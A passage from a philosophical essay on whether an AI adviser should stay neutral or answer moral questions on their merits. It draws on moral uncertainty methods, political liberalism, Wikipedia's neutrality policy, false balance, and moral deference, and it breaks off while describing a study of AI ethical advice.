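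This seems neutral between the two of them, if moral language really does work this way. But it implies that their quarrel rests on an illusion, and each is probably surer of some moral claims than of any theory about presuppositions. Dworkin says that if he had to choose, he would rather believe that people have a special faculty of moral judgement, which sometimes fails, than that there is no moral objection to torturing a young child for fun in front of its mother. An error theorist could reply that she would expect him to be this confident, since she thinks the illusion is widespread.

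Error theory is not much use to an adviser. In IAI's *What If There's Nothing You Should Do?*, an error theorist argues that the best arguments for the theory apply to all judgements about what anyone should do, not only to moral ones. If so, there is nothing a person should do, even once she comes to believe the theory. For example, a diner who believes it cannot conclude that she might as well order the chicken, because that is also a judgement about what she should do.

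### "It depends on your culture"

People often say that right and wrong depend on culture. They may mean only that cultures have different moral views, which is true. But if they mean that an act is wrong only where people disapprove of it, they have taken a moral position. Dworkin points out that a person who says this about abortion must accept that there is no moral objection to it in a society that approves of it. A Catholic who thinks abortion is wrong everywhere would disagree with that person, and so would a feminist who thinks women everywhere are entitled to choose it.

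Suppose a young woman asks whether her parents may marry her to a man she has refused, and an adviser says that it depends on her culture. If most people around her approve of such marriages, the adviser has told her that her parents are right. On this view a reformer is always wrong at first, because she is judged by the standards of the majority she disagrees with. The adviser also has to decide which culture is hers. If her parents moved from a village in Pakistan to Bradford before she was born, the answer may depend on whether the adviser uses the standards of the village, her street or Britain as a whole.

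A relativist might define wrongness by people's reactions, so that genocide is wrong because most people recoil from it. Dworkin replies that genocide would then cease to be wrong if most people stopped recoiling. The relativist could tie wrongness to the reactions of people as they are now, but she would still have to say that genocide would not have been wrong if we had evolved to be untroubled by it. These are claims about when genocide is wrong, and most people would reject them.

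Many people are drawn to relativism because they think it is arrogant to judge other cultures by the standards of their own. Dworkin notes that this reason is itself a moral conviction. It also seems to apply to every culture, including those that see nothing wrong with judging their neighbours. Relativism may still be true, and some philosophers defend it carefully, but an adviser who relies on it should give the young woman an argument for it, as should an adviser who tells her that forced marriage is always wrong.

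### Having no opinion

An adviser can avoid all these claims by saying that she doesn't know. Dworkin thinks people often confuse this with saying that there is no right answer. Someone who has considered the arguments about abortion and finds none stronger than the others is entitled to say she is uncertain, without any further reason. But if she says there is no right answer, she is claiming that no argument could make one side's case stronger than the other's, and that claim needs as much support as either side's position.

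Dworkin gives an example from art. He thinks that Picasso was a greater painter than Braque, but he denies that either Picasso or Beethoven was greater than the other, or that they were exactly equal. He needs a theory to defend this, and his theory is that we can judge an artist's achievement only as a response to a particular artistic tradition, so we can make only rough comparisons between traditions. Someone who says that abortion has no right answer also needs a theory, but few people who say this have one.

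The difference between being unsure of the answer to a moral question and believing it has no answer matters in practice. Dworkin mentions an argument the Catholic Church has made to people who are undecided about the moral status of a fetus. They should still be against abortion, the Church says, since they would otherwise risk accepting a terrible wrong if a fetus does have a person's right to life. This argument might persuade someone who is uncertain, but it cannot persuade someone who is convinced that the question has no answer, because she does not think it could turn out either way.

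Uncertainty can be neutral as a belief. A person who suspends judgement on abortion, and speaks only for herself, allows that either side may be right and contradicts neither. If she adds that everyone else should be uncertain too, she contradicts both the convinced Catholic and the convinced feminist, because she is telling them that they are overconfident. Whether they are overconfident depends partly on how much informed people disagree.

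Action is different, because there is often no third option. One can believe that eating meat is wrong, believe that it is not, or suspend judgement, but at dinner one either eats the chicken or leaves it. A pregnant woman who postpones a decision about abortion until she is certain will probably have a child. The ancient Greek sceptics, who aimed to suspend judgement about everything, had to explain how they decided what to do. Sextus Empiricus answered that a sceptic follows appearances, including hunger and thirst and the laws and customs of the place. A sceptic in a town that eats meat will therefore eat it, just like his neighbours who think there is nothing wrong with it, though his beliefs may be neutral.

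Dworkin's statue example shows how the need to act changes the question. Congress orders an agency to put up a statue of Picasso or Beethoven, whichever was the greater artist. The agency may agree with Dworkin that neither was, but it still has to decide what to do. It can consider which statue the public would prefer, or which would do more to encourage an interest in the arts. It could also build nothing, but it would need a reason for that too, and the difficulty of ranking the two artists is not one.

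A person who asks for advice is in the agency's position. She may first ask whether abortion is wrong, but if nobody can tell her, she still needs to know what to do. An adviser who says "I don't know" answers the first question honestly but doesn't help her with the second. Nor can she simply take the cautious option, because it may be unclear which option that is. Opponents of the Church's argument can reply that it would be terrible to make a woman carry a pregnancy against her will if the fetus turned out not to be a person. To decide between the two arguments, the adviser would have to consider how likely each view is to be correct and how bad it would be to act on it if it were false.

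### Weighing moral theories by their probability

The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord take this approach in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They treat doubt about morality much as most of us treat doubt about facts. A driver who thinks there is probably no child behind a parked van still slows down, because hitting one would be far worse than a short delay. In the same way, a person who thinks eating meat is probably permissible might still have reason to avoid it.

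Suppose someone has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, of 0.6 that eating meat is permissible and 0.4 that it is wrong. Eating meat scores 1 on the first view, perhaps for the pleasure of the meal, and −10 on the second. Abstaining scores 0 on both. She could follow the likelier view. She could also calculate the expected value of each option by multiplying its score on each view by her credence in that view and adding the results. Or she could rescale the two views before this calculation so that each has the same amount at stake, which changes the −10 to −1.

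| Method | Eating | Abstaining | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier view | 1 | 0 | Eat |
| Expected value, scores as given | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4 | 0 | Abstain |
| Expected value, equal stakes | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 | 0 | Eat |

The three methods use the same credences, and the last two differ only in how many units on one view are worth one unit on the other. If eating is *k* times as bad on the second view as it is good on the first, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4*k*, which is negative when *k* is more than 1.5. She should therefore abstain if wronging an animal, on the second view, is more than 1.5 times as important as the pleasure of the meal on the first.

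The choice of 1 also affects the result. Someone who thinks that eating meat is permissible need not think it better than abstaining. If both score 0 on that view, the pleasure of the meal no longer counts, and even a credence of 0.01 that eating meat is wrong is enough to give abstaining the higher expected value.

### Exchange rates between theories

There seems to be no neutral value for *k*. We can convert miles into kilometres because both measure distance, but a view on which only pleasure counts and a view on which animals have rights do not obviously measure the same thing. Each view may rank its own wrongs, and perhaps imply how much worse one is than another, but neither implies how many spoiled dinners are as bad as one violated right. If we multiplied all the animal-rights scores by 100, that view would still rank every choice in the same order, but it would have far more influence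 on the expected value.

If we take the scores as given, we therefore favour the view with the largest numbers. Even a view we barely believe can override all the others. If a person is 99 per cent sure that eating meat is harmless and scores 1, but gives 1 per cent credence to a view on which it scores −1,000, the expected value of eating meat is 0.99 − 10, or about −9. MacAskill and his co-authors call this problem fanaticism.

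Equal stakes prevent this and seem fair, but they leave out part of what a committed vegetarian believes. She thinks that killing an animal for food is far worse than missing a good meal, and rescaling removes that difference before the calculation begins. When there are only two options, equal stakes also always favour the likelier view, because the expected value of eating meat is then the credence that it is permissible minus the credence that it is wrong. The diner could reach the same answer by checking which credence is higher.

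With more than two options, the result can depend on options that nobody intends to take. Suppose a friend has cooked the chicken and the diner could also walk out in disgust, though the diner has never considered it. On the view that eating meat is permissible, walking out scores −9 because it insults the friend. On the view that eating meat is wrong, walking out scores 0, like abstaining. The scores on each view now span 10 points, so to equalise the stakes we divide all of them by 10. Eating is then better than abstaining by only 0.1 on the first view and worse by 1 on the second. The expected value of eating is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1, or −0.34, so the advice changes from eating to abstaining.

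For theories whose scores cannot be compared directly, MacAskill and his co-authors suggest equalising the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. They argue that this gives each theory equal influence. With two options, it gives the same result as equal stakes, and in the dinner example it also changes the advice when walking out becomes an option. Rescaling over every choice a person could ever face would avoid such reversals, but somebody would have to list those choices.

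No exchange rate seems to be neutral. An adviser who takes the scores as given sides with people who think a great deal is at stake, and one who equalises them sides with people who think little is. She also has to decide whose credences to use. If she uses her own, the user has to defer to her about morality, and if she uses the user's, she may be relying on prejudices. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the diner needs to decide whether *k* is more than 1.5, which is easier to think about than whether eating meat is wrong.

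### Uncertainty about the method

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct is likely to be unsure which method to use as well. She might treat this doubt in the same way, by averaging. Suppose she is equally divided between taking the scores as given, which puts eating at −3.4, and equalising the stakes, which puts it at 0.2. The average is −1.6, so she should abstain. But averaging gives more influence to the method whose score is further from zero, which equalising the stakes was meant to prevent. If she rescales the two methods so that they count equally, they cancel out and she has no answer. She would need a third-level method to choose between averaging and rescaling, and a fourth-level method to choose the third.

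The regress does not matter when the methods agree, because she does not need to know which one is best. If her credences were reversed, so that she thought it 60 per cent likely that eating meat is wrong, she would abstain if she acted on the likelier view. She would also abstain if she went by expected value, whether she took the scores as given (−5.6) or equalised the stakes (−0.2).

When the methods disagree, a diner with a credence of 0.4 that eating meat is wrong has to stop somewhere, and no further calculation can settle where. Dworkin thought that any reason for giving up a conviction is itself another conviction, and that the most we can do is reflect and see what we still believe. The diner can keep reflecting on whether to equalise the stakes, but meanwhile she has to decide whether to eat the chicken.

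## The case for a limited neutrality

Christians and Jews disagree about whether Jesus was God. Averaging their beliefs could not settle the matter, yet Americans of both faiths expect their government to take no view on it and to leave both groups free to worship. Liberal Currents gives this as an example of neutrality that works, and adds that even Catholic integralists, who want Catholicism to be the state religion, accept radical limits on religious coercion.

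Philosophers who defend a limited neutrality think an institution can be neutral among some parties, in some respect and to some degree, and that this is worth having even though nobody can be neutral among all views. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value because it rests on other values that need not be neutral. In his example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden.

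### Rawls's three kinds of neutrality

John Rawls wanted principles of justice that a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist could each accept without giving up their beliefs. In his 1985 essay *Justice as Fairness*, he proposed to apply the principle of toleration "to philosophy itself", so that a democracy's public idea of justice would depend as little as possible on disputed philosophical and religious doctrines. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguished three possible meanings of neutrality.

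A procedure has procedural neutrality if we can justify it without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality, consistency and an equal chance for each side to be heard. Rawls does not claim procedural neutrality for his own theory, which contains much more, including the idea that citizens are free and equal.

He does claim neutrality of aim, which means that the state must not set out to favour any comprehensive doctrine (his term for an outlook on life as a whole, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism). This rule protects only doctrines that respect the principles of justice, so a religion whose followers want to persecute heretics is not entitled to the same chance to flourish as the others.

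Rawls concedes that neutrality of effect is impossible. He considers religious sects that want to keep their children away from the modern world. The state will still require the children to learn their civic rights, for example that leaving the faith is not a crime. Some may then leave, though that is not the purpose of the lesson.

*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites Rawls for the claim that nobody can achieve all three kinds of neutrality at once. But Rawls never wanted all three, and he thought the word "neutrality" was unfortunate. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), he also denied that a liberal theory of justice can use ideas of the good only as means to other things.

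The philosopher Gerald Gaus sets out Rawls's argument in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*. A constitution is legitimate only if all reasonable citizens can accept it. Every reasonable outlook is irreconcilable with some other reasonable outlook that a citizen holds, so a legitimate constitution cannot require people to endorse any one outlook. But there is a political conception, a set of ideas about citizenship and fair cooperation, that no reasonable outlook contradicts, so a legitimate constitution can rely on it. The argument depends on whether such a conception exists and on who counts as reasonable.

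### Retreating to common ground

Charles Larmore shares Rawls's aim and describes how people might pursue it. *Illusions of Difference?* (Young, 2002) quotes his norm of rational dialogue, under which people who disagree should retreat to the beliefs they still share and use them either to resolve the disagreement or to bypass it.

Suppose two parents, Meera and Tom, sit on a committee that decides what a school serves for lunch. Meera thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food and wants the school to stop serving meat. Tom sees nothing wrong with killing animals for food.

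Meera and Tom first set aside, for this decision, any belief the other rejects. Meera cannot argue from the premise that a chicken has a right to live, and Tom cannot argue from the premise that God gave people animals to eat. They then look for beliefs they share, and agree that it is wrong to make an animal suffer for a trivial gain, that every child should get a proper lunch, and that parents should normally decide what their children eat.

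Next they see how much they can resolve from their common ground. Meera shows that the school's supplier packs its chickens so tightly that they can barely walk, and that a better farm would add only a few pence to each meal. Given his own beliefs, Tom has to admit that the school should change supplier. But they cannot settle whether painless killing is wrong this way, so they leave that question aside. Since both think parents should decide, the school can offer a meat dish and a vegetarian one.

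Meera may be unhappy with this. If she is right that killing animals is wrong, the school is still paying people to do it. Sandel similarly complained that people who set the question of abortion aside must assume the Church is mistaken. It's also unclear why Tom should keep talking if he could outvote her. Larmore admits that rational dialogue alone does not rule out force, so he adds a norm of equal respect. Under this norm, we treat other people as capable of thinking and acting on reasons, and so do not rely on force alone to make them comply. In *Respect for Persons*, Larmore (2005) says explicitly that political liberalism rests on this moral idea.

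Neither parent has to doubt what they believe. Larmore thinks we should back off from a belief only if we have positive reasons to doubt it, and he refuses to base neutrality on scepticism, because reasonable people also disagree about whether anyone can know what a good life is. He also thinks that the longer people discuss the most important matters, the more they disagree. He applies neutrality mainly to constitutional principles, so applying his procedure to a school menu goes further than he intended.

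### Equal treatment

Patten's neutrality of treatment depends on how far the state accommodates each way of life, not on what the parties can agree on. In Patten's example, a state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in a rival way of life at 25 per cent accommodates the rival less, even if it didn't intend to discourage anyone and neither way of life gains or loses followers. By contrast, a local authority that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket alike. Patten thinks it has not taken sides even if the town has many softball players and so few cricketers that they may never get a game together.

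Patten's reason for neutrality is fairness. If a local authority uses general taxation to build an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing for anybody else, lacrosse players are using the state to make other people pay for their hobby. Those people then have less money to live by their own conception of the good, which Patten thinks everyone should have a fair opportunity to do. The state's reason to be neutral is stronger when a policy touches religion, sexuality or family, but other considerations can outweigh it. Patten would accept a modest subsidy if it saved opera from disappearing, though he thinks it would still be slightly unfair to taxpayers who don't care for opera.

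Patten describes several ways to treat people neutrally. A state can stay out of an area, as when it separates church and state. It can provide something useful to nearly everyone, such as a fire service that protects the synagogue along with every other building. It can also give each group its own form of help, as when a town that has built a skateboard park also builds a swimming pool and squash courts.

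Raz thought complete neutrality was unattainable, but he conceded, in a remark quoted by Dai and Xiao, that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Tax rates of 15 and 16 per cent are closer to neutral than rates of 15 and 25. This answers critics who argue that nobody need try to be neutral because nobody can be perfectly neutral. No referee is perfectly fair either, but we still try to appoint impartial ones. Fisher and colleagues have built on the same idea with eight techniques for approximating political neutrality in AI. But comparing degrees of neutrality requires a scale, and most moral disputes don't have one as clear as a tax rate.

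### Gaus's stricter test

Rawls and Larmore apply neutrality mainly to constitutional fundamentals, while Gaus applies it to every law. He presumes that people should be free, so anyone who wants to coerce them must offer a justification that each of them has reason to accept. He even lets citizens reject a law on religious grounds. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) explains that tests of this kind rest on the moral idea that we respect people by not compelling them to act against their own best reasoning.

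Gaus (2009), in *The Moral Foundations of Liberal Neutrality*, addresses the worry that no law would pass such a test, leaving us with anarchism. Some laws can pass, because each person compares a proposed law with having no law on the matter, rather than with the law she would like best. For example, a villager considering a proposed hour for ending loud noise at night would compare it with having no limit, even if she would prefer a different hour.

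| Resident | Preferences, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Nurse on early shifts | 9 pm, 11 pm, 1 am, no rule |
| Retired teacher | 11 pm, 9 pm, 1 am, no rule |
| Drummer | 1 am, 11 pm, no rule, 9 pm |

The drummer would rather have no rule than a 9 pm rule, so the 9 pm rule fails. All three would rather have either an 11 pm rule or a 1 am rule than no rule, so both pass and the village can vote between them. The opera subsidy that Patten would allow fails if even one taxpayer has good reason to prefer no subsidy.

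Under Gaus's test, therefore, whoever does best without a law can veto it. Sunstein's argument about the New York bakeries applies here, because "no law" is also a baseline that favours some people. A bakery owner who profits from long hours could block a limit that all his bakers want.

### Disagreement about justice

People disagree about justice as well as about the good life. Some think a high inheritance tax is theft, while others think large inheritances are unjust. If disagreement about religion obliges the state to stay neutral on religion, it is hard to see why disagreement about inheritance does not oblige it to stay neutral on inheritance too. But the state cannot do that, because it has to set a tax rate, even if that rate is zero. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* sets out the objection that political liberals treat the two kinds of disagreement differently without a principled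 reason.

Jonathan Quong, who defends Rawls's approach, replies that disagreements about justice differ in structure from disagreements about how to live. He calls a disagreement foundational if the parties share no premises by which to judge each other's arguments, and justificatory if they share such premises but draw different conclusions. In 3:16am's *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he says that reasonable disagreements about justice are justificatory "by definition", because he defines reasonable people as those who see society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. A monk and a hedonist who argue about how to live may share no such premises, but two reasonable people who argue about inheritance tax are arguing about what a fair system requires. An heir can therefore recognise the state's reason for taxing his inheritance as the right kind of reason,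 even if he thinks it mistaken.

*The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* disputes this solution. The solution works well for disputes about inheritance tax, but less well for disputes about who is owed justice. Opponents and defenders of abortion can agree that all citizens are free and equal and still disagree about whether a fetus has any claim on them. Chickens are not citizens and do not cooperate with people on fair terms, so a person who thinks slaughterhouses are unjust will find little in Quong's ideal to support her. Her dispute with meat eaters looks foundational if it is about justice, and calling it a dispute about the good life treats her objection to killing as a matter of personal taste.

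### Who counts as reasonable

Young makes a similar complaint about Larmore. Larmore describes a reasonable person as one who thinks and converses in good faith and uses the general capacities of reason as best she can, a description Young finds "painfully general". Young argues that Larmore uses the word "reasonable" to limit both the disagreements that a theory of justice has to accommodate and the people it has to satisfy. Yet Larmore accepts that a person can be reasonable in his sense without being committed to equal respect.

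Defenders of neutrality therefore face a problem however they define "reasonable". If it covers everyone who argues honestly, some reasonable people will reject liberal principles. If it covers only people who already accept those principles, liberals can guarantee agreement, but any other group could do the same by defining the word to suit its own views. A Catholic philosopher could define reasonable people as those who accept the Church's account of natural law, and then claim that every reasonable citizen can accept a ban on contraception.

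Quong treats pluralism as a fact about liberal societies, where people whose basic rights are secure will always disagree, rather than as an outside problem that liberals have to solve. He openly accepts that this means giving up any claim to be neutral towards people who reject the liberal ideal. Patten also excludes some people, but he gives them a reason. Someone who demands a fair opportunity to live by his beliefs but wants to deny it to others contradicts himself. This argument doesn't apply to a persecutor who never asked for fairness and only wants power.

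I think the objection defeats any claim to be neutral toward everyone, but it still allows neutrality among people who accept certain terms. In a democracy, those people may be most of the population, and they still have plenty to disagree about.

### From the state to an AI adviser

Most of these arguments concern coercion, so they are weaker when applied to an adviser than to the state. A friend who tells you to give up meat, for example, has not made you pay for her way of life. Patten says that governments have a general reason, based on fairness, to be neutral, which does not apply in the same way to individuals.

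A friend advises only a few people, though. Suppose ten million voters ask the same AI system about a referendum, and its answer changes one in every 200 votes, all in the same direction. That is 50,000 votes, which could decide a close result. Without coercing anyone, the developer would have the kind of influence that makes people want broadcasters to be impartial. The argument from scale is weaker if voters use many systems that lean in different directions.

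Trust provides a narrower reason for neutrality. If someone consults a system because she believes it is impartial, and the developer has tuned it to favour one party, the developer has deceived her. But the developer could end the deception by disclosing the slant, without making the system neutral. Equal respect doesn't clearly require neutrality either, though it counts more clearly against manipulation. Larmore's norm rules out relying on force alone, and an adviser who gives her opinion along with her reasons treats the user as someone who can think.

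Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than the true moral theory. Without such principles, some people would impose their values on others. He considered looking for a consensus on human rights, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, and combining people's views through voting or a similar method.

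Gabriel gives developers a good reason to choose principles for AI systems that people on different sides can accept. But his argument doesn't show that these principles must require neutral answers, because people might agree on a principle that lets a system give its opinion when a user asks for it.

Patten's account is the easiest for a developer who wants neutral answers to apply. If a system's essays against abortion rights are half as long as its essays for them and carry a warning at the top, it treats the two sides unequally, much as a government does when it taxes one side at 15 per cent and the other at 25. The developer can correct this without knowing how the essays would affect anyone's opinions.

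### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have practised a limited neutrality for more than twenty years. Like an AI developer, they cannot force anyone to do anything, but many people read and trust what they write. Their neutral point of view policy requires them to represent fairly, and in proportion, all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic.

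One of their methods is attribution. An editor may write that the philosopher Peter Singer argues that eating meat is wrong, but may not simply write that it is wrong. A meat eater can accept that Singer argues this, so the editor has bypassed the dispute in Larmore's sense. Editors are not supposed to attribute plain facts this way, because "astronomers believe that the earth is round" would suggest a doubt that hardly anyone has.

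Editors also give each view "due weight", in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources rather than in opinion polls. They treat views neutrally by this measure, which they have chosen openly. A belief that half the public holds may get a single sentence if few experts defend it. Editors leave the views of tiny minorities out of general articles, but those views can have their own articles. For example, editors do not weigh up the flat-earth theory in the article on the earth, but they describe it in another article.

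Wikipedia's neutrality therefore depends on which sources count as "reliable", much as Rawls's depends on which views count as "reasonable". Editors decide which sources are reliable by discussion, and publish a list of their verdicts on those they discuss most often. In 2025 Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who has long accused it of abandoning neutrality, called for it to end source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject.

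The most prominent recent dispute concerned the war in Gaza. In 2024, editors renamed an article "Gaza genocide", dropping the reference to allegations from its title. In November 2025, the other co-founder, Jimmy Wales, objected that the article stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. He considered this a highly contested claim that editors should attribute to those who make it. Editors who defended the wording pointed to the scholars and human rights bodies that had reached the same conclusion. The policy requires editors to attribute seriously contested claims and to state established facts without attribution. The two sides disagreed about which kind of claim this was, and about how much governments' denials should count against scholars' findings.

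Even when editors agree, attributing views to the people who hold them suits an encyclopedia better than an adviser. Someone who reads about the ethics of eating meat learns what Singer and his critics think, but that would not answer her question if she had asked an adviser whether she should stop eating meat.

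## The case for answering on the merits

If a patient asks whether to take antibiotics for a cold, a good doctor says no rather than setting out the case for each side, because antibiotics don't work on the viruses that cause colds. Some philosophers think moral advice should work the same way. In their view, an adviser owes people the answer that the reasons best support, with as much confidence as those reasons justify. If the reasons are evenly balanced, she should say so, and her answer will be neutral. Otherwise, she has no reason to aim for neutrality, and she can take a side and still be impartial, as a judge can when ruling for one party.

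### Perfectionism

The corresponding view of the state is perfectionism, which holds that a government may promote good ways of life and discourage bad ones. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz defended it by appealing to personal autonomy, a value that liberals more often cite in favour of neutrality. He argued that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. If a man gambles away his children's savings, the fact that he chose freely does not make it any better. People also need worthwhile options, and some of these, such as marriage or a career in music, exist only because a society supports them. A government that cares about autonomy therefore has a reason to support good options over worthless ones.

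Raz thought governments should use coercion only to prevent harm, because it reduces autonomy. To help people live well, they could use gentler means, such as subsidies and taxes. He also thought that there are many good ways to live, that nobody can combine them all, and that none is best, so a perfectionist need not rank a nun's life above a surgeon's.

In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), George Sher found fault with each of the main arguments for neutrality. One of them is that nobody knows which way of life is best. Sher replied that such doubts apply equally to claims about justice. If they are a reason for the state not to promote the good, they are also a reason for it not to enforce rights, including any right citizens have to a neutral state.

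Many people resist perfectionism because they don't trust governments with so much power. That worry is weaker for advisers, who can't coerce anyone, though it is stronger for a developer with millions of users than for a single adviser. Raz also believes there are many good ways to live, so an adviser won't always have a verdict to give. A woman who must choose between a job abroad and living near her elderly father may have two good options that no argument can rank, and an adviser who answers on the merits should tell her so.

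### False balance

In August 2017, the BBC's *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor, about climate change. Lawson said, wrongly, that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years, and the presenter did not correct him. Ofcom later ruled that the programme had broken its rules on accuracy. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they did not need to include people who deny climate change to be impartial.

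Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, which was a mistake because climate scientists were far less divided.

Presenting both sides equally can mislead even readers who have the correct figures. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read one comment from each side. When most economists agreed, these participants thought the panel was more divided than the other participants did, although everyone had seen the same numbers.

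Moral questions can produce false balance too. An adviser who set out the best case for and against a husband's right to beat his wife would suggest that there were some good reasons for it. Hardly anyone wants a balanced answer there, so even people who favour balance have to decide which questions call for it. If they decide by asking which views have good reasons behind them, they are already judging the merits. Otherwise they need another test, such as how many people hold each view.

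### Which questions to teach as open

Teachers face the same choice. They can teach a question as open, by presenting several views and leaving pupils to decide, or as settled, by trying to show them that one answer is correct. In the 1970s, some writers on education called an issue controversial whenever a number of people disagreed about it. The philosopher Robert Dearden objected in 1981 that even an ignorant person could then make an issue controversial by denying the accepted answer. Dearden proposed that an issue is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason.

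Michael Hand defends this test, which he calls the epistemic criterion. He thinks schools should teach children to base their beliefs on reasons. A teacher who presents a question as open when there are decisive reasons for one answer misleads her pupils about the strength of those reasons. Hand thinks she should give them the arguments and aim to persuade them, rather than drill the answer into them.

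The epistemic criterion has two main rivals. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy's test, in *The Political Classroom* (2015), is whether an issue is live in public debate, for example in courts and election campaigns. Others would teach a moral question as settled only if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal liberty, settle it. The three tests give different results for slavery, capital punishment and same-sex relationships.

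| Question | Are contrary views reasonable? | Do people disagree in public? | Do liberal public values settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is slavery wrong? | Settled | Settled now, but open in the United States in 1858 | Settled now, but disputed in 1858 |
| Should the state execute murderers? | Probably open | Open in the United States | Disputed: Britain has accepted a treaty ban, while the US Constitution mentions capital crimes |
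| Are same-sex relationships wrong? | Settled, according to Hand: they are not | Open in many countries | Settled that the law must allow them, but not whether they are wrong |

Slavery is the strongest counterexample to the test of public disagreement. An American teacher who applied that test in 1858 would have taught slavery as an open question, because politicians were debating it. Under the epistemic criterion, the question was already settled if the arguments available at the time were decisive. Arguments against slavery had been available since at least 1688, when Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against it.

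Capital punishment shows that applying the epistemic criterion can require ethical judgment. In 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raises, lowers or has no effect on the murder rate. People who know this can still disagree about whether a murderer deserves to die. Someone who thinks that every execution violates a basic right will say that the question is settled despite this disagreement. A teacher can't tell whether it is settled without working through the ethics herself.

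In a 2007 article, Hand went through the arguments that gay sex is wrong, found that none succeeded, and concluded that schools should teach that there is nothing wrong with it. A test of public disagreement gives different results in different countries. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2019 whether society should accept homosexuality, 94 per cent of Swedes and 7 per cent of Nigerians said yes. Liberal public values cover only part of the question. They imply that a state should let a gay couple live together, but a devout Catholic can agree with that and still think the couple are sinning.

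The same Catholic could object to Hand. Whether God exists is presumably an open question by Dearden's test, and if God's wishes bear on what is right, it is unclear how a school can treat the morality of gay sex as settled. Hand could reply that an argument can start from a reasonable premise and still fail at a later step, and that many Christians deny that God forbids same-sex relationships. This reply may be correct, but a teacher who relies on it is judging a theological question.

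The epistemic criterion is the best of the three if the adviser judges well, because only it would have let her say in 1858 that slavery was plainly wrong, whatever politicians and the courts thought. But if she judges badly, she will close questions that ought to stay open. In 2014, Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith suggested a compromise called soft-directive teaching, in which a teacher says what she thinks and why, and makes clear that her pupils may reasonably disagree. This suits an adviser who has a view and knows she might be wrong.

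### Borrowed verdicts

Even a correct verdict may not be what a person needs. The philosopher Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, because she can't explain why it is wrong or apply the explanation to other cases. If someone offers her mussels, she has to ask her friend again. Hills also thinks a person deserves less credit for doing the right thing if she does it only because someone told her to.

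Sarah McGrath finds this kind of deference puzzling. Nobody thinks less of a person for asking an expert whether a mushroom is poisonous, but many people are uneasy when someone who knows all the facts about farming still relies on another person to tell her whether eating meat is wrong. If there are moral truths, as realists believe, it's not obvious why she shouldn't ask someone better at finding them. McGrath suggests that the difference is partly that we can check a mushroom expert's reliability by seeing who falls ill, but have no comparable way to check whether someone is a moral expert.

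Hills's argument is strongest against an adviser who gives only a verdict. If Eleanor's friend explains that farmed chickens suffer, and that their suffering matters more than the taste of a meal, Eleanor can work out for herself that mussels may be different. A balanced answer might list the suffering and the taste, but it wouldn't explain how to weigh one against the other, which is the part she finds difficult.

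David Enoch gave another reply in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a war, and knows that a friend has judged past wars better than he has. If he follows his own judgement anyway, he is more likely to support an unjust war, and other people will suffer for it. Enoch agrees that the person loses something by deferring, but thinks he should not let others suffer to preserve his own moral achievement. Similarly, Eleanor can stop eating chicken tonight on her friend's advice and work out the reasons later.

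All this assumes that the adviser is more reliable than the person who asks. Raz's theory of authority includes this condition explicitly, holding roughly that a person should follow an authority if she would then act more in line with the reasons that apply to her than if she worked them out herself. He made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, which might include whom to marry.

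### AI systems and the New York Times Ethicist

To meet Raz's condition, an AI system would have to judge moral questions better than its users. *Limitations of Computational Morality* observes that proposals to improve people's morals with AI assume both that moral expertise is possible and that developers can build it into machines. McGrath's problem of checking applies to both assumptions.

One response is to test models on cases with clear answers. In May 2023, researchers gave 28 models about 1,400 dilemmas, half clear and half ambiguous. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) reports that most models chose the common-sense action in clear cases, such as stopping for a pedestrian, though 11 of the 28 endorsed faking a foul in basketball. In ambiguous cases, most split their choices about evenly, although a few large commercial models had firm preferences.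 An even split seems right for an adviser who answers on the merits, but a user who asks only once gets one definite answer and doesn't know that the next user may get the opposite.

Another response is to compare AI advice with an expert's. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral problems in The Ethicist, a New York Times column, usually telling them what he thinks they should do. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), GPT-4 answered 20 problems from the column in autumn 2023, after being given one of Appiah's replies as a model of style. The study recruited 187 people to judge the results: 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 18 academics and clergy.

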